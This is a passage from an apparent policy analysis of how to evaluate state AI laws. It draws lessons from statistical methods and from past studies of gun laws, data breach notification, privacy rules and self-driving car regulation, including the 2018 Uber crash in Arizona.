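Different starting dates complicate the other assumptions too. When every adopter starts together, a researcher can often work out whether a spillover makes the estimate too large or too small. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) found that this is much harder when starting dates differ, because the estimate is a weighted mixture of many comparisons, each with its own bias. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) found a similar problem when researchers record the wrong adopters or overlook early reactions. Adoption is easy to record incorrectly. For example, the Illinois law starts in 2027 but its audits start in 2028, so a data set that lists Illinois as an audit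 state from 2027 would be wrong for a year.

### When only one state has the rule

In 2026 California was the only state with a frontier AI law in force. When only one state has adopted a rule, researchers often use synthetic control. They look for a weighted mix of other states whose outcomes closely matched that state's before the rule, then use the mix to estimate what would have happened there without it.

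For example, a mix of 50% Washington, 30% Massachusetts and 20% Texas might have followed California's rate of AI incidents for the five years before California's law started. If the mix has 10 incidents per million people in the year after the law starts and California has 9, the law's estimated effect is −1 incident per million people. The method is useful when no single state is a good match. But an ordinary weighted average can't be higher than its highest member, so if California has more AI activity per person than any other state, no such mix will match it. A newer version allows negative weights, which improves the numerical match by extrapolating beyond anything the other states have experienced.

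To judge whether a gap of 1 is unusual, researchers repeat the calculation for every other state as if it had adopted the law. If California's gap is larger than nearly all the others, chance is a less likely explanation. This works only if the states are interchangeable, meaning that California's figures would have been no more erratic than Vermont's without the law. Schell, Smart and Morral (2022) warned in *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* that this rarely holds unless researchers restrict the comparison to states that resemble the adopter. They wrote for RAND, an American research organisation that spent ten years studying gun laws, and advised treating any study of a single adopting state as exploratory.

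Restricting the comparison to similar states leaves fewer gaps to rank. If only nine states resemble California, there are ten gaps, and California's would be the largest one time in ten by chance alone, so even the most favourable result would be weak evidence.

### How few adopters limit a test

Austin and colleagues worked out the same limit for staggered laws. If one of eight states adopts a rule early and another adopts it late, there are 8 × 7 = 56 possible arrangements. A researcher can calculate the estimate for each arrangement and find the share that are at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the rule did nothing and each arrangement was equally likely. Its lowest possible value is 1/56, or about 0.02, so this test can produce a statistically significant result, which by convention requires a p-value below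 0.05.

Suppose, however, that the researcher wants to know whether the rule worked in one particular state. That state must then be one of the two adopters in every arrangement. It could adopt first or second, and any of the seven other states could be the other adopter, so there are 14 arrangements and the lowest possible p-value is 1/14, or about 0.07. However large the effect, the p-value could not fall below the 0.05 threshold. If the researcher looks only at the period before the second state adopts, there are 7 arrangements and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.14.

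Austin and colleagues partly avoided this with a smoothing method that uses the real estimate's distance from the others as well as its rank. This gives finer p-values, but they are still based on thirteen alternatives. It remains unclear how often such a test would detect a real effect in a single state.

Using all fifty states makes the minimum much smaller, but the test then assumes that every state was equally likely to adopt the law. So far only states under Democratic control have passed frontier laws, and removing the states that were never likely to pass one may leave a pool not much larger than eight.

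Another common approach is the jackknife, in which researchers drop one state at a time to see how much the estimate changes. Austin and colleagues tested both methods by randomly assigning made-up laws with no effect to states in real survey data on women's weekly earnings from 1979 to 1999. They then counted how often each method produced a false effect. A sound method should produce one about 5% of the time.

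With forty states and one adopter at each of two dates, the jackknife gave a false alarm about 17% of the time. With ten adopters at each date, the rate was about 6%. It rose to 13% when only two states were left without the law, so a rule that nearly every state has adopted is also hard to evaluate. For the average effect, the false alarm rate of the method that counts possible arrangements stayed close to 5% throughout.

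### Laws with the same date and different content

When few states have adopted a law, researchers can group states with similar laws and estimate an average effect. Austin and colleagues used the minimum wage to show what such an average can hide. Between 2001 and 2007, the federal minimum stayed at $5.15 an hour while thirteen states in their data raised their own above it (Illinois in 2004, three states in 2006 and nine in 2007). The increases reduced teenage employment by an average of roughly 5% (an effect of −0.052, p = 0.004).

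The estimates for individual states ranged from −0.105 in Michigan to 0.016 in Montana, and only those for Illinois and Wisconsin were statistically significant. The size of the increase did not explain the spread. Michigan and Montana had both acted in 2007, with increases of 19% and 25%.

These figures do not prove that the minimum wage reduced teenage employment in Michigan and raised it in Montana. Some of the spread is probably chance, and some may come from states whose employment was already on a different path. The average across states can still be accurate if these errors cancel out, for example if employment would have drifted up anyway in one adopting state and down equally far in another. Errors in an estimate for a single state cannot cancel out this way. The estimate a legislator would most like to have therefore requires the strongest assumption, which is that employment in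 that particular state would otherwise have followed the same path as in the comparison group.

New York, Illinois and Colorado all have AI laws that start on 1 January 2027. A data set that recorded only the year of each state's first AI law would group them together, although Colorado's law addresses a different problem from the other two. Leaving Colorado out would help, but New York and Illinois will also differ once the Illinois audits start. A legislator could use their average to study frontier laws in general, but would learn little from it about whether to require an audit.

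### Requirements that arrive together

The three main duties in California's SB 53 (safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports) all began on the same day. Suppose a perfect study found that the law prevented 6 harms. Each duty might have prevented 2, the frameworks might have prevented all 6, or incident reporting might have prevented 8 while time spent on the frameworks caused 2. More data from California would not show which of these happened, because the state never had one duty without the others.

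Researchers can separate the effects of the duties only by comparing places that have them in different combinations or adopted them at different times. Murphy and Morral (2026) describe the same problem with gun laws in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*. States often pass several related gun laws within a few years, and the shorter the gap between them, the less certain any estimate of one law's effect. Some combinations never occur. For example, no American state with otherwise permissive gun laws requires owners to register their firearms, so nobody has evidence about what registration would do there.

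Some researchers add the laws up into a score instead of separating them. In 2013, the scorecard of the Brady Campaign, a gun control group, gave a state 11 points for background checks on all private sales, 6 for requiring people to report lost or stolen guns, and 5 for letting officials refuse permits to carry a concealed weapon. A state that replaced the last two laws with the first would keep the same score even though its policy had changed. Murphy and Morral advised against scores that reduce a state's whole policy to one number. They were more favourable to grouping laws that are meant to work in the same way, which also gives researchers more adopters to study.

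By that standard, researchers could reasonably group the three frontier laws to test whether transparency duties reduce incidents. An index that also included Colorado's law and rules on AI-generated images would measure little more than how willing a state is to regulate AI.

The Illinois audit requirement offers the best opportunity to isolate the effect of a single duty, since New York's law is otherwise much the same. But the largest developers must obey both laws, so if an Illinois audit leads one of them to fix a weakness, New York benefits too. Comparing developers above and below the Illinois revenue threshold would largely avoid this problem, if there were enough developers to compare.

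### Gun deaths in fifty states

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate of −6 from the first example could be due to chance. If harm reports arrive independently, a place that averages 40 a year will often get 34 or 46. Difference-in-differences combines four such counts, and its typical error is the square root of their sum, √(40 + 30 + 38 + 34), or about 12. The data are therefore consistent with any effect from about −29 to +17. If the rule's true effect were −6, a study of this size would detect it only about 7% of the time.

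That 7% is the study's statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If every count were a hundred times larger, the estimate would be −600, with a range from about −830 to −370, and there would be little doubt that reports had fallen more in the adopting states.

Actual states also have recessions, crime waves and changes in policing, which make the figures vary more than this simple calculation allows. Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, measured power with real data. They took the firearm death rates of all fifty states from 1979 to 2014, picked states and starting dates at random, and pretended that those states had passed a gun law. They altered the rates as if the law had raised or lowered deaths by the equivalent of 1,000 a year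 nationwide, about 3% of the total, and checked how often each of more than 100 statistical methods detected this effect.

They chose 1,000 deaths because policymakers would care about an effect that large. By one official estimate, raising the drinking age from 18 to 21 saved about 826 lives a year on American roads. Ending all mass shootings would save fewer than 1,000.

| States with the law | Average power of all models | Best model, immediate effect | Best model, effect builds over five years |
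|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| 15 | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| 35 | 21% | 50% | 22% |

A law with no effect would give a significant result in the right direction about 2.5% of the time, so the typical model did little better than chance when three states had the law. Under the most favourable conditions, when 35 states had the law and its effect was immediate, even the best model would have missed the effect half the time.

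These figures are also optimistic. Schell and colleagues knew exactly how quickly the effect would appear, while a researcher studying a real law has to guess. They also assigned the laws at random, whereas real gun laws are correlated with a state's politics and demographics, and adjusting for those differences makes estimates less precise.

#### Significant results can mislead

The same simulations showed how often methods find effects that don't exist. A standard difference-in-differences model, weighted by population and without any correction, showed an effect for 62% of laws that did nothing. The best available correction reduced this to 20%, four times the intended rate. Based on the methods used in published gun studies, Schell and colleagues suggested that the real false-alarm rate was closer to one in six than the intended one in twenty.

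Low power also distorts significant results when the law has a real effect. With power of 5%, an estimate typically has to be about six times the true effect to count as significant, so a law that prevented 1,000 deaths would be reported as preventing at least 6,000. Nearly one in five significant results would wrongly suggest that the law increased deaths. Journal editors and campaigners notice significant results more than inconclusive ones, so the first striking finding about an AI law will deserve some suspicion.

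Schell and colleagues recommended reporting the range of effects that fit the data, with the probability of each, instead of labeling the result significant or not significant. A regulator could use a finding that a rule probably helps and is very unlikely to do serious harm, even if it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

#### Ten years of reviews

RAND's reviews of gun policy research show the same difficulty. The first edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* covered 67 studies. The fifth and last scheduled edition, which RAND (2026) released in January, covered 207 studies and 18 types of policy. RAND was more confident than in earlier editions that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides, but it still found many areas without rigorous research. RAND rates the evidence for each pairing of a policy with an outcome, such as waiting periods and suicide.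 According to The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, few pairs get a rating above "inconclusive".

A law with an inconclusive rating may still work. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) stressed that policies without good evidence "might well be quite effective". Opponents of AI regulation would make the mistake RAND warned against if they cited a study that found no significant effect but didn't mention its statistical power.

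Comparing states has produced fairly clear answers about some gun laws. A RAND study in 2020 estimated a 97% chance that laws on keeping guns away from children were associated with fewer gun deaths. Terry Schell told the public broadcaster Ideastream Public Media (2020) that researchers could evaluate the laws in the study because so many states had tried them. When only a couple of states have a law, Schell said, "you're just never going to reliably detect" its effect.

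### AI harms are harder to count

From January 2027 three states will have frontier laws in force, which corresponds to the top row of the table. A rough extrapolation from RAND's figures suggests that a gun law with three adopters would have to cut deaths by about 15% for the best model to detect the effect 80% of the time. That is five times the effect used in the simulations. An AI rule could have an effect that large on a particular harm, since companies can change a product faster than gun owners change their habits. But the comparison would usually miss smaller effects that are still worth having.

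Those figures also depend on 36 years of records and roughly 30,000 deaths a year, whereas SB 53 is less than a year old. Frontier laws are meant to prevent disasters so rare that comparing yearly counts between states is very unlikely to show whether the laws work. Researchers could instead count less serious events, such as security breaches or dangerous model behaviour in tests, but they would need evidence that reducing those events also reduces the disasters.

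Gun research also has the advantage that every state records deaths, whatever its gun laws. For many AI harms, the law being studied may also create the record. California requires developers to report serious incidents, so a state without such a law may have no official figure to compare with California's. If that state relies on voluntary reports or news stories, California will seem to have more incidents because it counts them more thoroughly. In the first example, the 40 and the 30 would come from different ways of counting, and the 38 and the 34 might not exist.

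Colorado's law is a better candidate for this kind of study. Employers and lenders turn down applicants every day, so even a modest change in the refusal rate could be detectable. Researchers would need records of those decisions from before 2027, both from Colorado and from states without a similar law. The records would also have to let researchers tell mistaken refusals from justified ones.

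## What natural experiments with privacy law found

American states have had different rules on personal data since at least the 1990s, and researchers have used those differences as natural experiments for almost twenty years. No other digital rules have such a long record of varying from place to place. Some of the rules also resemble the new AI laws, because they limit what companies may do with personal data or require them to report incidents.

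### Notices about stolen data

In 2003 California began requiring organisations to tell people when someone may have taken their personal information. By 2018 every US state had a data breach notification law like this. Legislators hoped that people who received a notice would check their accounts or freeze their credit, and that companies would protect data better to avoid sending one. Both responses should reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses another person's details, for example to open a credit card.

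In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tested this with a difference-in-differences design. They used the number of identity theft complaints from each state to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, in every half-year from 2002 to 2009. They adjusted for income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud and related credit laws. The published version estimated that the notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. A late draft had estimated 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

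A design like this can give misleading results if states pass laws because identity theft is getting worse. Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not pass their laws earlier or faster than others. Chance also seems to have played a large part in the passage of the first law, in California. Joe Simitian, who helped introduce it, said it passed because of "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents.

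The estimate changed a lot before publication. HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not So Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quoted an early draft that found no statistically significant effect. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* described a result, based on data up to 2007, that the laws reduced identity theft by only 2% on average. Even in the late draft, the estimate depended on how the researchers measured the outcome. When they used complaints per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant.

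The study's main weakness is that it counted complaints, not thefts. One survey estimated that 8.9 million Americans were victims in 2005, while the FTC received about 248,000 complaints, or one for every 36 victims. If a notification law raised the share of victims who complained from 2.8% to 3.0%, the increase would hide a 6% fall in thefts. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting how often newspapers in each state mentioned identity theft, and their result held. But newspaper coverage is a rough guide to how people respond to a breach notice.

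The size of the effect is also a little surprising. The complaints covered all identity theft, including cases that began with stolen wallets or post, and company breaches accounted for at most 35% of the cases with a known cause. To reduce all identity theft by 5.7%, the laws would have had to prevent about one in six of the thefts that began with a breach. Yet in one FTC survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored the notification letters. Better security at companies could explain the rest of the reduction, but the study did not measure it.

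Romanosky and colleagues rejected counting breaches, though it would seem more direct, because the laws themselves affected how many breaches were known. Companies had rarely disclosed breaches before they had to, so the number of known breaches rose after the laws passed.

### Later studies of the same laws

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, counted breaches using a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit organisation in California. They found that notification laws reduced neither the number of breaches nor the number of records exposed. The list may have become more complete as more states required disclosure, which could hide a real improvement.

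Vaaler and Greenwood's results on identity theft are harder to dismiss. They also found a significant fall for 2005 to 2010, but the effect disappeared when they extended the period to 2019. They described their results as precise estimates of no effect, not simply a failure to find one.

One explanation is that the notices worked only while they were new. Romanosky and colleagues had found some signs of this, and suggested that people might stop paying attention as more letters arrived. Another is that the comparison between states with and without laws became worse over time. By the end of 2009, only Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota had no notification law. Vaaler and Greenwood used two-way fixed effects, an older regression method that can use early adopters as a comparison group for later ones, so much of their comparison after 2009 was between states that already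 had laws.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) used a version of synthetic control designed for laws that start at different times. From about twenty years of FTC complaints, Kesari estimated that a state's first notification law reduced identity theft reports by 5.6%. This is close to the 2011 figure, but the method requires several years of data from before each law, so Kesari had to leave out California's 2003 law, which most other states copied.

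Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, also found a slight reduction, using data from 2005 to 2017. Most of the evidence is consistent with a small benefit, at least in the early years. But *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), written after two decades and fifty laws, still called the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

### Which parts of the notification laws helped

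Kesari also separately estimated the effects of provisions that vary between states, and these findings are more useful to a legislator. Some states require companies to notify a state regulator as well as the people affected, some set a deadline for notification, and some let people sue.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notify the people affected (the basic law) | −5.6% |
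| Also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Notify within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Let people sue | −3.4% |
| Cover encrypted data if the thief also took the key | −11.5% |
| Notify even if the company thinks the risk of harm is low | +4.9% |

The last row is surprising because a legislator might expect a law without exceptions to protect people better, since a company can't hide a serious breach by calling it harmless. But under such a law, people might get so many letters about trivial breaches that they ignore the important ones. Kesari acknowledged that extra notices might instead have led more people to report identity theft without causing more of it, but thought there was little evidence for this.

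These figures look more exact than they are. Kesari's summary table gives no margins of error, and the states within each average varied widely. For example, reports rose in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after those states let people sue, although the average fell. Some states may also have added several provisions at once, the same problem as with gun laws.

In an earlier study, Richard Sullivan and Jesse Maniff also found that notifying regulators, notifying credit agencies and letting people sue all helped. But as Kesari reported, they reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines, encrypted data and low-risk breaches. Their data stopped in 2015, and they looked at which provisions tended to occur in states with more or less identity theft. A legislator in 2024 could have found a published study to support either version of these three important clauses.

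Both studies found that notifying a regulator helped, and of all these provisions, this one is the closest to the incident reports in the frontier AI laws. A regulator can investigate and compare reports from different companies, while most customers can do little with a notification letter. This gives some reason to expect AI incident reports to be useful, although a dangerous model calls for a very different response than a stolen password.

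The researchers also gave opposite advice about national law. Vaaler and Greenwood blamed the state laws' failure on inconsistent standards and poor public information, and proposed a federal system with standards set by a body of experts. Kesari wanted any federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, because the more effective provisions had come from states that went beyond the basic law.

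### Medical privacy and hospital computers

When patients move between hospitals, doctors can treat them better if the hospitals share their records. Privacy rules could encourage sharing by reassuring patients, or they could make it so difficult that hospitals have less reason to buy record-sharing software.

Miller and Tucker studied 2,910 American hospitals in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2008), a draft of a paper they published the following year. About half the states had laws restricting hospitals from disclosing patient information without permission. The researchers knew when each hospital had adopted an electronic records system, and they recorded 19 changes in state privacy law between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen of the changes reduced protection, so the evidence from changes over time comes mostly from states that relaxed their rules.

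States with hospital privacy laws also had higher incomes and larger populations, which might affect how quickly hospitals buy computers. To separate the laws' effect from other differences between states, Miller and Tucker used instruments, which are factors that make a law more likely but affect the outcome in no other way. They chose the number of people in each state who had signed up to a national list to block sales calls and the strength of opposition to national identity cards, which both indicate how much people care about privacy. They used these to predict which states would have privacy laws, then checked whether hospitals in those states had adopted fewer electronic systems.

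"Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion: The Case of Electronic Medical Records," published in *Management Science* in 2009, estimated that state laws restricting hospitals' disclosure of patient information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by 24%. The trade publication *Health Imaging* reported that this corresponds to a reduction of 11% over each three-year period.

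Miller and Tucker also found evidence of how this happened. In states without a hospital privacy law, one hospital's adoption made a neighbouring hospital 7% more likely to adopt, presumably because the two could then exchange records. In states with a law, the effect was close to zero, and hospitals were less likely to choose software that worked easily with their neighbours' systems.

The instruments are the weak point. People who dislike identity cards may also dislike having their medical records on a network, and hospitals might respond to those patients even without a law. Miller and Tucker checked software that hospitals use only internally and found no significant effect of privacy laws on its adoption. This makes it less likely that hospitals in states where people value privacy are just slow to buy computers. It doesn't rule out that hospitals were responding to patients' privacy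 concerns, since patients who worry about sharing would have no reason to object to software that shares nothing.

### When consent rules came with money

In *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) examined a closely related question and got a different answer from that study, which on its own might suggest that privacy rules hold technology back. They studied health information exchanges, organisations that let otherwise unconnected hospitals and doctors share patient records.

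Some states had offered incentives for exchanges, usually funding, some had passed privacy rules, and some had done both. *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care* (Simmons, 2016), an account from Carnegie Mellon University, describes how researchers followed local health care markets every half-year from 2004 to 2009. Privacy rules alone led to fewer exchanges, which fits Miller and Tucker's result. Incentives alone produced no measurable gain. But in states that combined incentives with a requirement for patients' consent, the chance that a market had a working exchange rose by 11%.

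States with both funding and privacy rules saw a gain, although the separate effects of the two would have added up to a loss. One possible reason is that funding paid for the technology and consent made patients more willing to take part. Exchanges in these states did report fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns.

The states chose their own combinations of funding and consent rules. States whose legislatures could agree on both may have had hospitals and patient groups that already worked together and might have built exchanges anyway. The study counted exchanges but did not measure whether patients received better care.

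Later evidence on consent is mixed. EHRIntelligence's *Can State Policy Levers Catalyze Health Information Exchange Use?* reported on a study in which laws that gave patients a say were associated with 16% more use of exchanges. *Opt-In Consent Policies* found that requiring patients to opt in appeared to burden hospitals with less advanced technology, but was unrelated to how much information more advanced hospitals shared. The effect of the same clause may therefore vary between states, depending on the equipment their hospitals already have.

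Data that records only whether a privacy law exists is therefore a poor basis for policy. It would combine rules that reduced the number of exchanges with rules that increased it when the state also provided money. The average effect could be near zero even though both kinds of law had an effect.

### Europe's missing comparison group

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how organisations collect and use personal data and often requires a person's consent. It is much broader than the American laws above, but harder to study because it took effect throughout the Union on the same day, leaving no member state for comparison.

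Researchers studying the GDPR have to look for a comparison group outside Europe. They can use American companies, but the GDPR also applies to those that serve people in Europe. They can also use American visitors to the same websites, though a company may redesign its site for everyone. In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2024), Johnson lists the lack of a suitable comparison group among the main difficulties in this research, along with uneven compliance by companies and uneven enforcement by regulators. A small effect may therefore mean that the rule does little, or that few companies were obeying it yet.

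The GDPR also changes the data that researchers use to study it. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) analysed 1,084 online firms that used a web measurement service from Adobe. After the GDPR took effect, the service recorded 12% fewer page views by users in the European Union and 12% less revenue from them.

Suppose a site recorded 1,000 page views before the GDPR and 880 afterwards. Perhaps people viewed 120 fewer pages, and the site lost business. Or perhaps they viewed just as many, but some refused to let the site track them, so 120 views went unrecorded. In *Balancing Act*, Goldberg points out that if the entire fall came from unrecorded views, the GDPR would be giving people privacy. If it all came from lost visits, the law would be hurting online business while doing little for privacy. Goldberg and colleagues split the 12% fall into these two parts,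 which required more assumptions than measuring the total.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because app stores are international, it is difficult to find apps unaffected by the rule for comparison, so anything else that changed in the store in 2018 could distort the result. The number of departures also doesn't show how much people lost, since an app that left because it couldn't justify the data it collected might count as a success for the rule.

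Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in Europe and the United States. After the GDPR took effect, European companies made fewer deals and raised less money relative to American ones. American companies are a clear comparison group, but investors can move their money between the two regions. If ten deals that would have gone to Europe go to America instead, the gap grows by twenty. The estimate would then be twice the loss to Europe, and investors worldwide might lose nothing. The study also covered only the short run, when uncertainty about a new rule is greatest.

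American states could in principle provide better comparisons for broad privacy laws. California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020 and several states followed from 2023, so researchers can compare states whose laws started at different times with states that still have none. Kesari notes that lawsuits over data breaches rose dramatically after California's act. The rise shows that people used their new right to sue, but not whether companies had fewer breaches or collected less data.

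### Why researchers measured costs more often than privacy

Most of the GDPR studies that Johnson reviewed found that the law harmed firms, including their performance, innovation and marketing. Johnson also found objective improvements in privacy, but called the effect on consumers' welfare "elusive". The effects on firms are clearer than those on consumers' welfare partly because of which records exist.

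Companies count page views and sales to run their businesses. Tracy Miller (2025) points out in *How Privacy Policies Shape the Future of the Online Economy* that personal data help companies target advertising, the main source of revenue for many online services. If a rule interferes with targeting, the loss shows up in accounts that companies already keep. Investors' databases and app stores also keep records that researchers can use years later.

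Nobody keeps a similar record of the embarrassment people avoided or the information a company decided not to collect. In their hospital study, Miller and Tucker could cite an estimate that widespread use of electronic records would save $81 billion a year. The harms to privacy included incidents such as one in which confidential records on nearly 200,000 patients were offered for sale on a classified advertising website. Those patients lost privacy, but there was no accepted way to price that loss or to estimate how many similar cases the laws had prevented.

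People also disagree about what privacy is worth. In a 2005 poll that Miller and Tucker cite, 48% of Americans thought the benefits of electronic medical records outweighed the risks to privacy, and 47% thought the opposite. A researcher who gave everyone's privacy the same value would misrepresent about half of them.

Even when researchers can count a harm, its dollar value depends on whose losses they include. Romanosky and colleagues multiplied the number of thefts that the notification laws had apparently prevented by $6,383, the average amount stolen, and got a saving of about $87 million a year. But banks and shops bore most of the losses, and the average victim lost $422. Counting only the victims' own losses would reduce the saving to under $6 million a year. Neither figure includes thefts that nobody reported to the FTC.

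Supporters of privacy laws can reasonably reply that the laws can have benefits nobody has measured. Part of the case for notification laws is that people have a right to know when a company loses their information, whether or not a thief then uses it. A study of identity theft can't measure the value of that right. Studies of harm also can't measure the value of refusing tracking to someone who would never have noticed any harm from it.

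This reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a list of costs as proof that a law does more harm than good, but it doesn't show that the benefits are larger. Some benefits can be counted. Kesari cites researchers who signed up to 1,000 websites and checked whether the marketing emails that followed complied with the GDPR's consent rules. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law scholar, has argued that banks should have to publish their identity theft figures, and Romanosky and colleagues agreed. Those figures would have been a far better measure of identity theft than complaints, especially if banks had started publishing them before the notification laws took effect.

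### Whether legislators used the findings

Nearly all states had adopted breach notification laws before anyone published good evidence about their effects. Forty-five states had one by the end of 2009, and the first national estimate appeared in a journal in 2011. Nine states passed or brought in their laws in 2008 and 2009, when drafts of the same study were reporting little or no effect. Romanosky and colleagues explained the spread as ordinary copying, in which a law becomes harder to oppose as more states adopt it. Simitian gave another motive for the California bill. As a new legislator, Simitian wanted a bill that was likely to pass.

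Legislators may have made more use of evidence when they amended the laws. Six states began requiring notice to a regulator between 2018 and 2020, after Sullivan and Maniff had found that such a requirement helped. The states may have learned from this finding, but the timing is equally consistent with their copying each other's amendments. Kesari's stronger evidence came too late to influence them.

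The hospital research reached policymakers in Washington. In June 2009, while the Obama administration was promoting electronic records, the technology policy institute ITIF held an event, *The Cost of Privacy* (2009), to debate Miller and Tucker's findings. But Congress had already passed its main law on the subject that February. The law paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and required them to notify patients of breaches. Seven years after the law passed, Adjerid and colleagues published evidence that a similar combination of payments and privacy protection could work.

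## What self-driving car rules and mandatory crash reports revealed

Comparing states should be more likely to succeed for self-driving cars than for privacy law. Crashes are easier to count than losses of privacy, and police were recording them long before the first self-driving car. American states have also taken very different approaches to allowing these cars on public roads. But the companies that run the cars supply much of the data and choose which states to run them in.

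### Rules in California, Arizona and Texas

California regulates self-driving cars the most closely of the three. A company needs one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test with a human driver at the wheel, another to test without one, and a third, called a deployment permit, to charge passengers. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, and the 2026 changes did not change those requirements, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

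The DMV adopted those changes, its most significant since 2018, on 28 April 2026. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a company must now test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can get a driverless permit. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. Police can give the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty.

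Arizona has no comparable series of permits. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company sends the state a written statement that its cars can obey traffic law and will reach a safe condition if the system fails. It also submits a plan for how police should deal with the cars. Governor Doug Ducey established this approach through executive orders in 2015 and 2018, and the legislature made it law in 2021, according to the Goldwater Institute, an advocacy group that praises it.

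Texas used to let companies run driverless cars without state approval. A law passed in 2025 requires commercial operators to have an authorisation starting 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

| | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before commercial driverless service | Deployment permit, after a set test distance | Written statement and police plan | Authorisation and emergency responder plan |
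| Information for the state | Reports on crashes, miles driven, stranded cars and system failures | No regular crash or mileage reports under the driverless statute | A recording device in each car; a public complaint process |
| Latest major change | April 2026 | 2021 | May 2026 |

With its 2026 requirements, Texas has moved some way towards California.

### Uber's move to Arizona

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel. Twenty other companies had permits to test self-driving cars, but Uber did not, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told it to stop the same day. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because the rule covered only cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, and its cars needed constant monitoring. On 21 December, the DMV revoked the registrations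 of Uber's 16 cars.

The next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona. Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and accused California of holding back innovation with regulation. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 but kept testing heavily around Phoenix.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier movements each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms, and its system disabled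 the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and in May Uber closed its Arizona programme. Arizona kept the approach in an order that Ducey had signed in March, before the crash, and later wrote it into law rather than adopting California's permits. Uber let its California permit lapse, and the DMV said the company would need a new one to resume testing. California still went ahead with its planned rules for driverless cars, which took effect on 2 April, fifteen days after Herzberg's death. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

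### What one death can show

The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator failed to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Investigators reached these conclusions by reconstructing the crash. Comparing the two states' death counts would have added almost nothing. If testing had been equally dangerous in both states and covered the same distance, a single death would have had a 50% chance of happening in Arizona.

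It is also unclear whether California's rules would have saved Herzberg. They required companies to train test drivers and to report how often the drivers took over, but not to put two people in each car or keep the manufacturer's automatic braking on. The reports might have raised concerns. *The New York Times* reported after the crash that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while its competitor Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. But a company did not automatically lose its permit for reporting a poor figure.

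The case shows how a company's choice of state can mislead a researcher. Uber left California because it would not accept the state's conditions. If companies that avoid oversight also take more risks, states with lighter rules will have worse safety records even if the rules make no difference. Waymo was testing in the Phoenix area under the same Arizona rules, so those rules did not make every company behave as Uber did. But they did allow Uber to reduce its supervision of the cars without telling any state official.

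### Disengagement reports

California's takeover figures came from disengagement reports, which companies testing in the state had to file every year along with their mileage. A disengagement occurred when the self-driving system switched off after detecting a failure, or when the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Journalists and companies often ranked developers by miles driven per disengagement.

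The second part of the definition left a lot to each company's judgement. Suppose two companies run identical cars, and each company's drivers take control 100 times in 100,000 miles. One company reports every takeover and gets 1,000 miles per disengagement. The other replays each takeover in a simulator, decides that only 10 were necessary for safety, and gets 10,000, so its cars look ten times better.

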